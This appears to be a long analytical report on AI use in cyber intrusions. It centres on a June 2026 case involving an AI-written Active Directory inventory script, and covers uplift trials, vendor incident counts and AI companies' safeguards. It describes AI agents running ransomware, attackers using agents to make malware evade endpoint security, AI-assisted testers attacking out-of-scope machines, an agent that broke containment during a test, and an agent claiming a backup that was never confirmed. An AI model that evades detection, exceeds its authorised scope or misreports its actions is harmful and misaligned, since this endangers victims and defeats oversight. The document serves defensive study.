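The British trial's result was soon out of date. Four weeks after it appeared, in June 2026, RAND published *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026). The researchers had given the same challenges to Claude Code, a tool that lets a model run commands itself, using models available in April 2026. It solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The human participants had been allowed eight hours. The prompts contained no meaningful security knowledge, and the researchers stepped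 in only when a process hung.

In the later test, the researchers operated the tool themselves instead of recruiting novices, and nobody was defending the targets. Even so, a novice who could install Claude Code would presumably have done far better on the harder chains than the people in the trial, nearly all of whom failed them. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute estimated that the length of security task AI can complete on its own was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, it would have grown more than fourfold between August 2025, the date of the trial's models, and the June intrusion.

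The June intruder could therefore have used an AI agent to carry out much of the attack. But the script he left behind looks more like something an ordinary chatbot wrote, so the case is weak evidence of how much AI could help criminals by then.

The best evidence on how much AI helps experienced people is a trial in *Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). It matched 40 penetration testers, who attack systems with the owners' permission, in 20 pairs by experience. One randomly chosen member of each pair could use Claude Code, running a DeepSeek model. Everyone had eight hours to attack the same practice network from a computer running Kali Linux, which comes with a large collection of free hacking tools. The trial therefore measured how much AI helps people who already have those tools, which is the right comparison for judging uplift.

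Testers with AI made an average of 15.3 valid findings, against 5.6 for those without, and in 18 of the 20 pairs the tester with AI both found more and scored higher. All 40 got into the outer part of the network, but only 3 of the 20 without AI found anything on the internal machines, compared with 13 of the 20 with it. A tester without AI still got the highest individual score. When Yu and colleagues let the AI work alone, it made 22 findings but never reached the internal network. In one case it kept working on a website after a human tester had given up on the same site and moved his AI to a more promising target.

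AI assistance also had drawbacks that would matter to a criminal. Fifteen of the testers with AI attacked machines outside the permitted area, compared with two of those without it. Expert reviewers also rejected about a quarter of the AI-assisted group's findings. An intruder may not care about permission, but needless attacks on other machines give defenders more to notice, and false results waste time.

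This trial used one network and one AI system, and included no novices. The AI had its largest effect on getting into the network from outside. The June intruder did not need help with that step, because he had a stolen password and was on a domain-joined server within minutes.

Evidence conflicts on whether skilled or novice hackers gain more from AI. Mitchell (2026), in *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies*, reports on a hacking contest with 120 AI-assisted teams and 958 human-only teams. AI-assisted teams did much better than human-only teams among experienced competitors, but worse among less skilled ones. In the RAND trial, by contrast, novices appeared to gain more. The contest is weaker evidence because teams were not randomly assigned to use AI, so beginners who entered with AI may have differed from other beginners in many ways. The organiser, Hack The Box, which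 published the results as *Stop Hiring Like It’s 2025*, also sells security training.

*Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) followed 41 participants through a 24-hour university contest and recorded their conversations with an AI assistant. Experts gave the assistant more technical detail and got better results, while weaker participants often repeated a request, hoping for a better answer. But some participants who knew little about hacking and a lot about AI scored competitively, and a few beginners used the assistant to learn what they were missing. Because everyone in the study had AI, it cannot measure how much AI improved their performance. It does suggest that skill at using AI matters separately from skill at hacking, which may partly explain why studies that sort people only by hacking experience disagree.

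In *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?*, Schachner and Wachter (2026) observed one beginner, who was one of the two researchers, and concluded that AI made it easier to get started. A single volunteer who knows the purpose of the study is very weak evidence about criminals.

### What can be said about the June intrusion

The trials make it plausible that AI helps some attackers a great deal, but they do not show that it helped this one. How much AI helps depends on the person and the task, so an average from 40 penetration testers cannot be applied to an unknown attacker with a stolen password.

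The script probably contributed little. It was used in only one step, and free tools were available for that step. The intruder already had his login, and neither s5cmd nor SharpShares needs a map of the directory. If he never opened the script's lists, it contributed nothing to the theft. Any minutes it saved may not have mattered either, since about half an hour passed between the mapping and the arrival of s5cmd. If the script did make a real difference, the most likely reason is that a known tool would have set off an alarm and this one did not.

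That judgment covers only the script. The intruder could also have asked a chatbot how to use the stolen password, which program copies files fastest or what to do next, and none of that would appear in the victim's logs. AWS and Talos learned about such uses only because attackers left their own files where researchers could find them. Without the intruder's chat history, Huntress cannot tell whether he needed AI at every step or used it only to save typing.

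Huntress could answer part of the question with a lab test. It has already run Untitled1.ps1 on a test machine. It could run SharpHound and ADRecon on the same machine, with the victim's security software installed, and compare how long each took and which raised an alert. If the known tools also ran without an alert, the script's novelty gave the intruder no advantage. If the software blocked them but not Untitled1.ps1, the AI gave him a way past that software, though he might also have got past it by altering an old tool.

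## Judging how typical the case is

Nobody has measured what share of intrusions involve AI. Security companies publish counts from their own customers, but these differ widely. One company found three attackers using AI in a year, while another reported dozens of AI-assisted attacks in about six months. These counts can't establish how common cases like the June intrusion are. Published investigations are more useful for judging how advanced the attacker's use of AI was.

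### The published counts

Sophos' *Fake AI, real malware* gives the most detailed count. Sophos, which monitors other organisations' computers as Huntress does, reviewed 86 customer cases tagged for AI involvement between 2 July 2025 and 29 June 2026. It confirmed only 34 as AI-related attacks. In 25 of the others, harmless AI programming tools had set off an alert, and in the other 27 an AI keyword appeared only incidentally. Sophos then added four cases from its analysts' investigations, for a total of 38.

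In 35 of those 38 cases, the attackers abused AI products or their names. Most offered fake AI software, and in 26 cases they used the name of Anthropic's Claude as bait. Typically, a victim searched for an AI coding tool, landed on a counterfeit site and followed instructions that installed malware. The attackers appeared to use AI themselves in only three cases.

All three were among the four cases that analysts added, so the tags had not identified any attacker using AI all year. The 27 incidental matches suggest that the tagging relied at least partly on keywords, and an AI-written script doesn't have to mention AI. The June intrusion falls within Sophos's twelve months, and if the victim had been a Sophos customer, the tags would probably have missed it.

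Symantec's count is much higher. *How AI Revived a Stalled Attack on a U.S. Retailer* describes the retailer case as one of "dozens" of AI-assisted attacks that Symantec had investigated since May 2026, most of them in September. Symantec gives neither an exact number nor the total number of attacks it investigated, so readers can't calculate what share were AI-assisted. It also doesn't say whether several of the victims belonged to one campaign.

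*The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026), from Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, examined 405 malware samples that involved AI in some way, including fake AI products. Only 12 of them, or 3 percent, had appeared on customers' computers running the company's endpoint software. Most of the samples were demonstrations, security tests and researchers' submissions, so a large collection of AI malware is poor evidence of many attacks.

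Microsoft's figures describe one campaign. *Microsoft pins ConnectWise supply-chain attack to China-state aligned threat group* (Kapko, 2026) quotes Microsoft as saying that the attackers reached more than 2,250 tenants (individual organisations' areas of Microsoft's cloud services), making 2,900 sign-in attempts per minute. Microsoft also said most of the group's targeting failed, so 2,250 is not a count of successful break-ins.

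### Why the counts differ

The companies count different things. The campaign that Microsoft described could count as one attacker or as more than 2,250 targeted organisations. Unit 42's 405 files could include many that no criminal ever used.

The periods also differ, since Sophos's year ended in June and most of Symantec's cases came in September. Microsoft and the security company Bitdefender also describe AI-related intrusions from September, so the increase was probably real. But Symantec's analysts may also have become better at recognising AI.

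Many uses of AI also leave no trace on the victim's network, which could badly distort a count. Suppose a company handles 1,000 intrusions in three months and attackers use AI in 300 of them. They leave signs of it in 30, and the company's analysts recognise 10. The company reports AI in 1 percent of intrusions, when the true share is 30 percent. If another 30 intrusions show signs of AI in the next three months and the analysts recognise 20, the reported number doubles even though attackers have not changed their behaviour.

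Companies also see different victims. Sophos, Huntress and Unit 42 see mainly the machines where customers have installed their products. In Sophos's best-documented case of an attacker using AI, the attacker entered through a device Sophos was not monitoring, and Sophos found the AI-built tool only after the attack spread to protected machines.

Security companies also benefit commercially from publishing. Huntress sells a product for detecting such attacks and, according to IT Security Guru, presented its discovery as a "meaningful shift" in how attackers build tools. Sophos sells security controls, so it has a commercial reason to emphasise that existing ones still work. These interests affect which cases reach the public, though they don't make the findings false. A company has more reason to write about the first AI-written script it finds than the fiftieth, so published cases probably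 underrepresent routine ones.

### A scale of AI involvement

Companies don't agree on the terms either. Recorded Future's *AI Malware* lists five types of AI malware and notes a lack of consensus about how mature such malware is. Huntress used "AI-augmented" in the title of its post about Untitled1.ps1, but Sophos reserves that term for malware that contacts a model while running, and would class a script that AI wrote beforehand as "AI-generated". Adding up the two companies' "AI-augmented" cases would therefore combine different kinds of attack.

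The scale below sorts cases by how much of the work the attacker gave to AI, not by skill or damage.

| What the AI did | Who ran the intrusion | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote code before the attack | A person | Untitled1.ps1 |
| Helped build and test a toolkit | A person | The toolkit Sophos found in 2026 |
| Sped up most of the operation | A person using AI throughout | The 72-hour cloud intrusion |
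| Chose and ran commands | An AI agent, for some or all steps | JADEPUFFER, probably 3AM, attacks using ARTEX |

### Code written beforehand

The June intrusion belongs at the lowest level, because AI apparently wrote one script and a person did the rest.

Sophos has a similar case with much better evidence of AI authorship. An attacker broke into a financial services organisation and installed a custom remote-control program that received commands through the workplace chat service Slack. Sophos matched the program to a public code repository with two contributors. One was a human account that Sophos associates with the attacker, and the other was Claude, working as a coding agent. The repository's history showed them building the program over several days, so Sophos did not have to infer this from the style of the code.

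The evidence in another of Sophos's three cases is closer in quality to Huntress's. A ransomware attacker ran one PowerShell script with comments describing every step, and another with comments in Mandarin to map the internal network. The ransomware then encrypted its own ransom note, so the victim could not read the demand. Sophos considers AI-written tools possible, but says the evidence "should not be treated as proof that AI wrote the payload". Huntress called its own script "undeniably" AI-generated on similar evidence.

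### A toolkit built and tested with AI

Sophos' *Pointing a Cursor at evading detection* describes a longer project in which an attacker used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, to develop malware and test whether endpoint security products would catch it. One AI agent, running Claude Opus 4.5, set rules for several others, which tested tools, wrote documentation and set up machines. A person reviewed the results and directed the work.

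Sophos discovered the project after an unusual computer registered under a customer's account set off alerts. Files on that computer led Sophos to a repository containing the attacker's code and his instructions to the agents. From these, Sophos could tell how he had divided the work, which Huntress could not tell from a finished script. Sophos also linked the project to known ransomware and data theft operations.

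The toolkit included a panel that mapped Active Directory automatically, choosing each step from a fixed set of actions based on what it had already found. Sophos says the panel resembled AI but was not a language model reasoning for itself. An investigator who saw only its activity on a victim's network might have mistaken it for an AI agent.

McKerchar, Sophos's chief information security officer, writes in *When the "attacker" is an AI agent* that the attacker produced nearly 80 modules in days, not weeks. According to the project's own reports, almost all the modules got past the security products after several rounds of changes. Sophos found that the recorded test output did not necessarily support this, and it could not explain the discrepancy. The number of modules is good evidence of fast production, but not of how well the modules worked.

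### A person working faster with AI

At the next level, a person still runs the intrusion but uses AI for most of it. The Israeli security company Sygnia investigated an extortion attack that took about 72 hours and targeted an organisation's Amazon cloud systems. Infosecurity Magazine's *Threat Actors Uses Agentic AI to Rapidly Compromise Cloud Target* reports that a lone attacker obtained an access key through weaknesses in an internet-facing application. The attacker then used AI to search for more credentials, set up lasting access, copy databases and disrupt services at the same time.

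Sygnia found no new malware or previously unknown software flaws. It inferred AI use from the attacker's scripts, structured reports and highly parallel activity, according to *Sygnia*, Elektrine's summary of the findings. These signs fit AI use, but a well-prepared attacker with ordinary automation could also do many things at once. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1586* says the attacker "apparently" used AI and notes that Sygnia did not identify a model.

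Infosecurity Magazine's statement that the attack would have taken weeks without AI is an estimate, because nobody observed the same attacker working without it. The magazine also gives extortion only as the attacker's goal, whereas OODA Loop's *Lone Attacker Uses AI to Breach AWS Cloud Environment in 72 Hours* says that he successfully extorted the victim.

An earlier cloud attack was much faster. OECD's *AI-Assisted Attack Breaches AWS Cloud in Under 10 Minutes* (2026) describes attackers who gained full administrative access to an Amazon cloud environment on 28 November 2025. They used language models to survey the system, write code and gain higher privileges. Hackread's *Exposed AWS Credentials Lead to AI-Assisted Cloud Breach in 8 Minutes* reports that the attackers' script tried to reach made-up account numbers, which the investigators took as a sign of AI. Huntress's strongest clue,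 the server name in Untitled1.ps1, is the same kind of evidence.

The times for the two cloud attacks are not directly comparable, because the November figure covers only the time to gain administrative access, while Sygnia's covers the time from first entry to broad control of the cloud environment.

### An AI agent carrying out the steps

An AI agent can run a command, read the result and choose the next command itself. On 1 July, a week before Huntress's post, Clark (2026) published *JADEPUFFER*, which describes what the security company Sysdig considers the first documented case of ransomware run by such an agent.

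The agent entered a server running Langflow, a tool for building AI applications, and searched it for credentials. It then attacked a separate production server, encrypted 1,342 configuration records and deleted databases. It displayed the encryption key once without saving or sending it, so the victim could not have recovered the records even by paying.

Sysdig had an unusually good view of the agent because it had entered a server set up as a trap. Huntress's July review describes the Langflow server as the researchers' sandbox, and Clark mentions text that Sysdig had planted there. The agent's response to that text made sense only if it had understood the text. It also diagnosed a failed login and issued a correct fix within 31 seconds, and its code included explanations of why it was choosing particular databases. Clark also counts the payment address as evidence, but it is weak evidence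 of who was in control because he says a model may have invented it or the operator may have supplied a real one.

Clark calls the operation "end-to-end", which goes further than his evidence. Sysdig could not see the agent's instructions and did not see where it got the administrator credentials for the production server, so a person may have chosen the target and supplied the password. The agent claimed to have backed up the data before deleting it, but Sysdig could not confirm that any copy existed.

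Unit 42 investigated another intrusion in which an attacker left the detailed work to AI agents. It says he also told an agent to leave the victim an 80-page report on its security weaknesses. Since some attackers ask for reports, AD_Report.html is slightly weaker evidence of AI authorship than Huntress suggests.

**The 3AM attack on schools**

Baciu's *3AM Hits European Schools*, published by Bitdefender on 3 November, describes a September 2026 attack in which a person and an AI apparently shared the work. An affiliate of the 3AM ransomware group broke into a British school and created new trusts between Active Directory domains to reach other schools. Untitled1.ps1, by contrast, only listed existing trusts. New trusts are rare, and Baciu points out that defenders can easily set an alert for them.

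Baciu inferred from the timing of the commands that a person chose the tasks while a model handled the retries. When a command failed, the next attempt came 40 to 101 seconds later, whether the attacker had changed one detail or rewritten the whole command. Moving to a new task took minutes.

This evidence supports AI help better than it supports an autonomous agent. A person could also paste errors into a chatbot and return with a complete rewrite in under two minutes. Symantec inferred this kind of copying and pasting in the retailer case. Baciu acknowledges that Bitdefender could not rule it out because it had no access to the attacker's machine. The case may therefore belong one level lower.

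**ARTEX and the ConnectWise attack**

ARTEX is a program that coordinates a team of AI agents to test an organisation's security. Its developer released it publicly in 2026, and attackers soon began using it. Greig (2026), in *Microsoft blames ConnectWise attacks on Chinese state hacker using ARTEX AI agents*, reports that it was used against financial institutions in South Korea and Japan. The developer said on 8 October that he had intended it for learning and authorised tests, and that he would stop publishing updates. Stopping updates would not remove copies already downloaded.

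Microsoft's *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026) attributes an October attack involving ConnectWise to a group Microsoft calls Storm-0940 and considers aligned with the Chinese government. ConnectWise makes software for managing other organisations' computers. According to Greig, the attackers used stolen credentials for its backup service to get into customers' systems. In several other intrusions, the group gained privileged access less than three hours after first targeting an organisation.

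Microsoft linked the attack to Storm-0940 by matching internet addresses that ConnectWise had published with those in its own investigations. The match helps identify the attackers but does not show how much the agents decided for themselves. Microsoft calls the campaign "AI-driven" in its title, but says in its summary that the group used ARTEX to "accelerate" the compromise. In *AI, Scripts, Operator*, Huntress says its records are consistent with Microsoft's account, but describes "scripted tooling, steered by an operator". The ConnectWise attack probably combined agents, ordinary automation and human direction.

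The rate of sign-in attempts is also poor evidence of AI. Microsoft reported more than 111,000 failed logins on 11 October, which would take less than 40 minutes at 2,900 a minute, so that rate may describe a burst. In July, Huntress described a password-guessing campaign that made 81 million attempts in two weeks, an average of about 4,000 a minute, and did not mention AI.

Other ARTEX intrusions left more specific evidence. Huntress's *ARTEX Intrusions* reports more than 270 commands in an hour and leaked "intent IDs". If the IDs come from ARTEX itself, they are better evidence than tidy code or frequent commands because they point to a particular program. They still would not show which decisions a person had made.

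### Where the June case stood in July and stands now

Similar cases were already known when Huntress published the June case on 8 July. Proofpoint had found a PowerShell script that was probably written by AI in March 2024, and Huntress had described four suspected cases from 2025. The FortiGate attacker had used AI across a whole campaign, and JADEPUFFER had become public a week before Huntress's report.

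Other security companies also treat AI-generated malware as familiar. In ITPro's *Hackers are using AI to dissect threat intelligence reports*, Trend Micro's Robert McArdle says, "We already know that cyber criminals are using vibe coding," citing criminal forums and existing malware. Arctic Wolf found signs of AI use by several separate groups of malware writers. Some of the groups' samples did not run, which Arctic Wolf interprets as a sign that attackers revise a model's output until it works. Huntress inferred the same process from the words "FULLY FIXED".

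Attackers had used AI-written scripts before the Huntress case, but this evidence doesn't show how common such scripts were in intrusions by July. Sophos's search found very few but could easily have missed others. Symantec reported many more attacks, but most came after the Huntress case, and some may not have involved a script written in advance.

The Cloud Security Alliance nevertheless ranked it among the more clearly documented cases. That is fair for the script, because Huntress published the complete code and outsiders can check its clues. Many companies publish only excerpts or a description.

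Several other cases give better evidence of how an attacker used AI. AWS could read the FortiGate attacker's plans, and Sysdig published timed sequences of JADEPUFFER's actions. Sophos's repository history, which became public after Huntress's post, recorded the AI's contributions directly. The Alliance's judgement therefore holds for the code, but only weakly for the attacker's use of AI. Even a well-documented case may not be typical, because investigators are more likely to notice clumsy AI-written scripts than tidy ones.

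Huntress's emphasis changed within weeks. In July it said AI let mediocre attackers become "script factories" but didn't change the stages of an attack. *Huntress CEO* (Alspach, 2026) quotes the company's chief executive, Kyle Hanslovan, saying in August that autonomous hacking was "very much not theory anymore". He was responding to OpenAI's disclosure that its agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test. That breach was a failure to contain a test rather than a criminal attack, but attackers soon used agents against real organisations in the ARTEX intrusions.

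By December 2026, the June script was a modest example of AI use in an intrusion. Many attackers may still work this way, because asking a chatbot for a script takes less preparation than running a team of AI agents. Sophos found that attackers' use of AI lagged behind what the technology could do, but its cases ended in June and it called a few months "a long interval in this field", so counts from before September are a poor guide to what is typical now.

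## What the maker of the AI could have noticed or prevented

Huntress saw the script but not the conversation that produced it. If a company's chatbot wrote the script, that company could have seen somebody ask for a script to list users, computers and groups, but not the stolen password or the server where the script would run.

### Why one request says little

Administrators ask for scripts like this every day. Microsoft's website has a description and download link for one that searches Active Directory for users, groups and computers and can save the results as a CSV file. One option lets it return more than the default limit of 1,000 objects. Administrators and intruders both need that option to get a complete list from a larger directory.

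Other security work has the same problem. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks a model to find vulnerabilities in some code. The user may want to fix the code or to attack a system that runs it.

Suppose 10,000 people ask a chatbot for a directory inventory in one month, and 10 of them are intruders. A company that refused them all would turn away 9,990 administrators to stop the 10 intruders.

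Now suppose the company gives everyone the script but reviews accounts that have also asked for help stealing passwords. Half the intruders have asked for such help, as have one in 1,000 of the administrators, some of whom test security for a living. The company reviews 5 intruders and about 10 administrators, and misses the other 5 intruders. About one in three reviewed accounts belongs to an intruder, which makes human review worthwhile, but an automatic ban would hit mostly innocent people.

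### What else a company could look at

The AI's maker can learn more from later messages than from the first one. If Huntress is right that the intruder pasted errors back into a chat, those errors may have contained the names of servers or domains. Errors from several unrelated organisations in one week would be odd for an administrator with a single employer, though normal for an IT contractor.

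Evidence from outside the chat can be much stronger. *Cyber Operation* (OpenAI, 2025) describes banning accounts that were developing malware. OpenAI connected them to Russian-speaking criminal groups because it saw their users posting evidence of their work in a Telegram channel for such groups. In another case, OpenAI (2025) found that the email address behind a ChatGPT account had reportedly also sent phishing messages. Security companies had already written about the groups involved, so OpenAI could compare its accounts with their descriptions.

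Account history can also be misleading. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals who stole AI keys, the codes that let software use a customer's account. They used one stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Anyone who looked up that account would have found a legitimate customer, although a sudden change in the account's requests might have revealed the theft.

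*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) describes how Anthropic calculates a risk score from 0 to 100. The score adds up three parts: what the company knows about the person, how much the model contributed to the harm, and the actual or potential damage. Because the parts are added rather than multiplied, a zero for one part doesn't make the whole score zero, so the company can still notice a malware writer with no known victim. Guru and colleagues say the score measures how worrying a case is, not whether an attack will succeed.

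An unknown account's request for an inventory script would presumably score low on all three parts. A report from the victim's investigators could raise the score for damage, and probably for the person too, but only after the intrusion.

### What AI companies did in 2026

**Rules on what a model may do**

In July 2026, Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* listed two categories of request that the company blocked by default. The first was work that is almost always malicious, such as writing ransomware or copying out large amounts of data. The second was high-risk work that defenders also do, such as exploiting vulnerabilities or developing offensive security tools.

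Untitled1.ps1 does not fit the first category, because it packs the data but does not send it anywhere. It could fit the second if the user had said he was mapping a victim's network, but there would be little reason to put it there if he had only asked for an inventory.

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (May 2026) lists activities that the company blocks even for approved defenders, including stealing credentials, deploying malware and exploiting other people's systems. The script does none of these, so either company's model would probably have answered a request that sounded like an administrator's.

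**Automated monitoring**

OpenAI said in February that automated classifiers would look for signs of suspicious cyber activity. Google said in May that it used classifiers and protections inside its Gemini models, and disabled malicious accounts. Monitoring is more relevant to the June case than a rule applied to each request separately, because it can connect a harmless-looking script with what the same account does next.

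The maker of an AI model can notice misuse only if it can see enough of how the model is used. Some business customers have agreements that the AI company will keep none of their data, which leaves investigators little to search later. *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026) reports on an Anthropic system meant to combine such agreements with automated monitoring for misuse. The maker's checks can also be limited when customers use the model through another company's service. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* notes that Amazon's Bedrock service does not yet support human review of automated safety flags.

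**Bans and threat reports**

Guru and colleagues published their study on 3 June 2026, coincidentally the day of the intrusion. It covers 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity over the previous year, after automated safeguards or its investigators found them. Of these, 560 had used Claude in developing malware, a category that includes custom scripts, but only 54 had used it to move between machines in a network. The June intrusion looks like the more common pattern, in which attackers use AI to prepare a tool but do the work inside the network themselves.

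The study also found that account discovery, which includes listing a network's users, rose 8.9 percent between the first and second halves of the year. Exploitation of Active Directory was comparatively rare. These findings don't measure how often criminals ask for inventory scripts, because the study covers only banned accounts whose malicious activity Anthropic could describe in detail. It would probably not include an intruder who asked for one ordinary script and nothing else.

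A ban before June might have inconvenienced the intruder if he used an account that had already attracted attention, but a later ban could only have protected later victims. Threat reports are even less likely to feature someone like him. Anthropic's September report, for example, covers only the most notable and novel of the operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026.

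**Verified access for security professionals**

In February OpenAI began a trial of verified access, in which users who prove their identity and describe legitimate work get fewer refusals. By April it was expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*. Anthropic already had a similar programme, which it divided into three tiers in October. By December the tiers worked as follows.

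| Anthropic's tier | Who can apply | Examples of permitted work | Target time for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Incident response, malware analysis, writing detection rules | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Organisations | Authorised attacks on systems, building tools for them | Two weeks, but currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Organisations | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | None |

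Individual applicants need a government identity document and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations must confirm that they use security measures such as multifactor login, which make it harder for an intruder to take over a verified account. Anthropic generally requires participants to let it retain their data so that it can watch for misuse.

Verified access would have made little difference to a request like the June intruder's. Anthropic says users do not need it for everyday work such as reviewing code or sorting security alerts, and a directory inventory is no more sensitive than that. An AI company could restrict inventory scripts to verified users, but then the sole administrator of a small firm would have to prove his identity to get a routine report.

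### Refusing more or refusing less

The best argument for refusing inventory scripts is that the intruder might then have used a known tool, which security software is more likely to recognise. He might also have given himself away by asking for several versions of a refused script.

But a refusal would have hindered the intruder little if the server's software let such tools run, and it would get in administrators' way every day. Few people have a legitimate reason to ask for ransomware, so refusing to write it does little harm. It makes sense for AI companies to be strict about ransomware and lenient about inventories.

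Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders have met high refusal rates across leading models. An analyst who finds a script like Untitled1.ps1 may want a model to explain what it does, and a filter that reacts to the script's content could block the analyst as well as an attacker.

In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton describes being blocked while using Claude for security work. Anthropic approved him for dual-use work a few days after he applied. That is quick for a planned project but too slow for an intrusion like June's, in which the intruder brought in the upload tool half an hour after mapping the directory, so security teams need to arrange access beforehand.

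When Anthropic launched its Claude Fable 5 model in June 2026, it said the safeguards sometimes caught harmless requests but triggered in less than 5 percent of sessions on average. That average is a poor measure of the burden on defenders, because most sessions presumably have nothing to do with security. Anthropic later reduced the false alarms, but in its safety documentation for Fable 5.1 it still expected its classifiers to block some harmless uses. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), from October, says the safeguards on its generally available models "block most cyber work".

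OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) introduced two levels of access for verified users in August, called Blue and Red. In OpenAI's internal test of advanced requests, such as developing chains of exploits, its general model GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5 percent with the usual safeguards and 2.0 percent with Blue access. A specialised model available with Red access completed 95 percent.

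Blue access removes the filters around the model, but the model still refused nearly all of these requests. The test does not show how the model would respond to a request for a directory inventory, which is far less sensitive. OpenAI recommends Blue access for most defenders, including incident investigators.

Stricter rules also help only if they work against malicious users, and safeguards gave little protection against such users in the logs that Cisco Talos studied.

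### Models that anyone can download

Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how it responds. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run the model privately. The developer of such an "open-weight" model cannot see what these users ask it, ban them or withdraw their copies.

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) wrote in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that monitoring, classifiers and bans all depend on controlling access. A developer can still train a model to refuse harmful requests before releasing its weights, but people who have the weights can often undo that training. Some models refuse little to begin with. GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused none of the offensive cyber tasks that the non-profit SaferAI gave it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught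 the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated on 16 October 2026 that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, performed about as well on cyber tasks as the leading closed models had six to seven months earlier. In July, AISI had estimated the gap at four to seven months, but it tested different models on different tasks, so the two estimates do not show that the gap grew.

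CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models. That gap matters for finding new vulnerabilities or running a long attack without help, but hardly for writing a simple script like Untitled1.ps1. Proofpoint's case from March 2024 suggests that such a script doesn't need a leading model.

The intruder would not have needed expensive equipment either. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models able to run on a consumer graphics card matched the leading models within a year. If that still held in June 2026, a good home computer could run a model roughly as capable as the best models of mid-2025. Even perfect safeguards at every company with a closed model would not have stopped the intruder from getting a script like this.

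Open-weight models have advantages for defenders too. AISI notes that users can run them without sending data to the provider and that a provider cannot later change or withdraw them. An investigator could use one to analyse PowerShell logs that contain passwords without sending them to an AI company. Restrictions on publishing weights would take this option away from investigators as well as intruders.

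### What would show that a safeguard failed

Nobody has publicly identified the model in the Huntress case. It may have been closed or downloaded, and there may have been more than one, so nobody can show that any company's safeguards failed. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers may use different models at different stages of their work. Each company would then see only part of that work.

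Huntress has published the full script, so an AI company could search its own records for it. A conversation that produced the same title and placeholder server name before 3 June would be strong evidence of where the script came from. Conversations after 8 July would be much weaker evidence, because anybody could have pasted the published script into a chatbot to ask what it did. The company would also have to check whether its model wrote the text or the user supplied it.

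A match would identify an account, but not necessarily the intruder, who might have copied the script from someone else or used a stolen account. If Huntress has the network addresses and times of the intruder's logins, it could share them with the AI company to compare with its own login records. An address found in both sets of records would be weak evidence if it belonged to a popular VPN service, and much better evidence if the account's conversations that day also mentioned the victim's servers.

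The company would then have to disclose what the user asked and how its safeguards responded. If he said he had broken into a network and still got the script, the safeguards failed. If he asked for an inventory as an administrator would, the model did what its maker intended, and the question is whether monitoring should have caught other activity on the account. Refusals before the final version would suggest that the safeguards worked at first and later failed.

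Finding no match would prove little. The company might have deleted the conversation or never kept it, and the script could have come from a competitor's model or one running on the intruder's own computer. Police might learn which model wrote the script if they seized that computer and found a log of the intruder's prompts.

Some companies can already compare evidence from intrusions with information from their own AI models. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) draws on investigations by Mandiant, Google's incident response business, and on information from Gemini. Huntress makes no comparable AI model, so it would need another company's cooperation. Anthropic says it shares findings about misuse with authorities and industry partners. Huntress does not say whether it sent the script to any AI company before publishing it.
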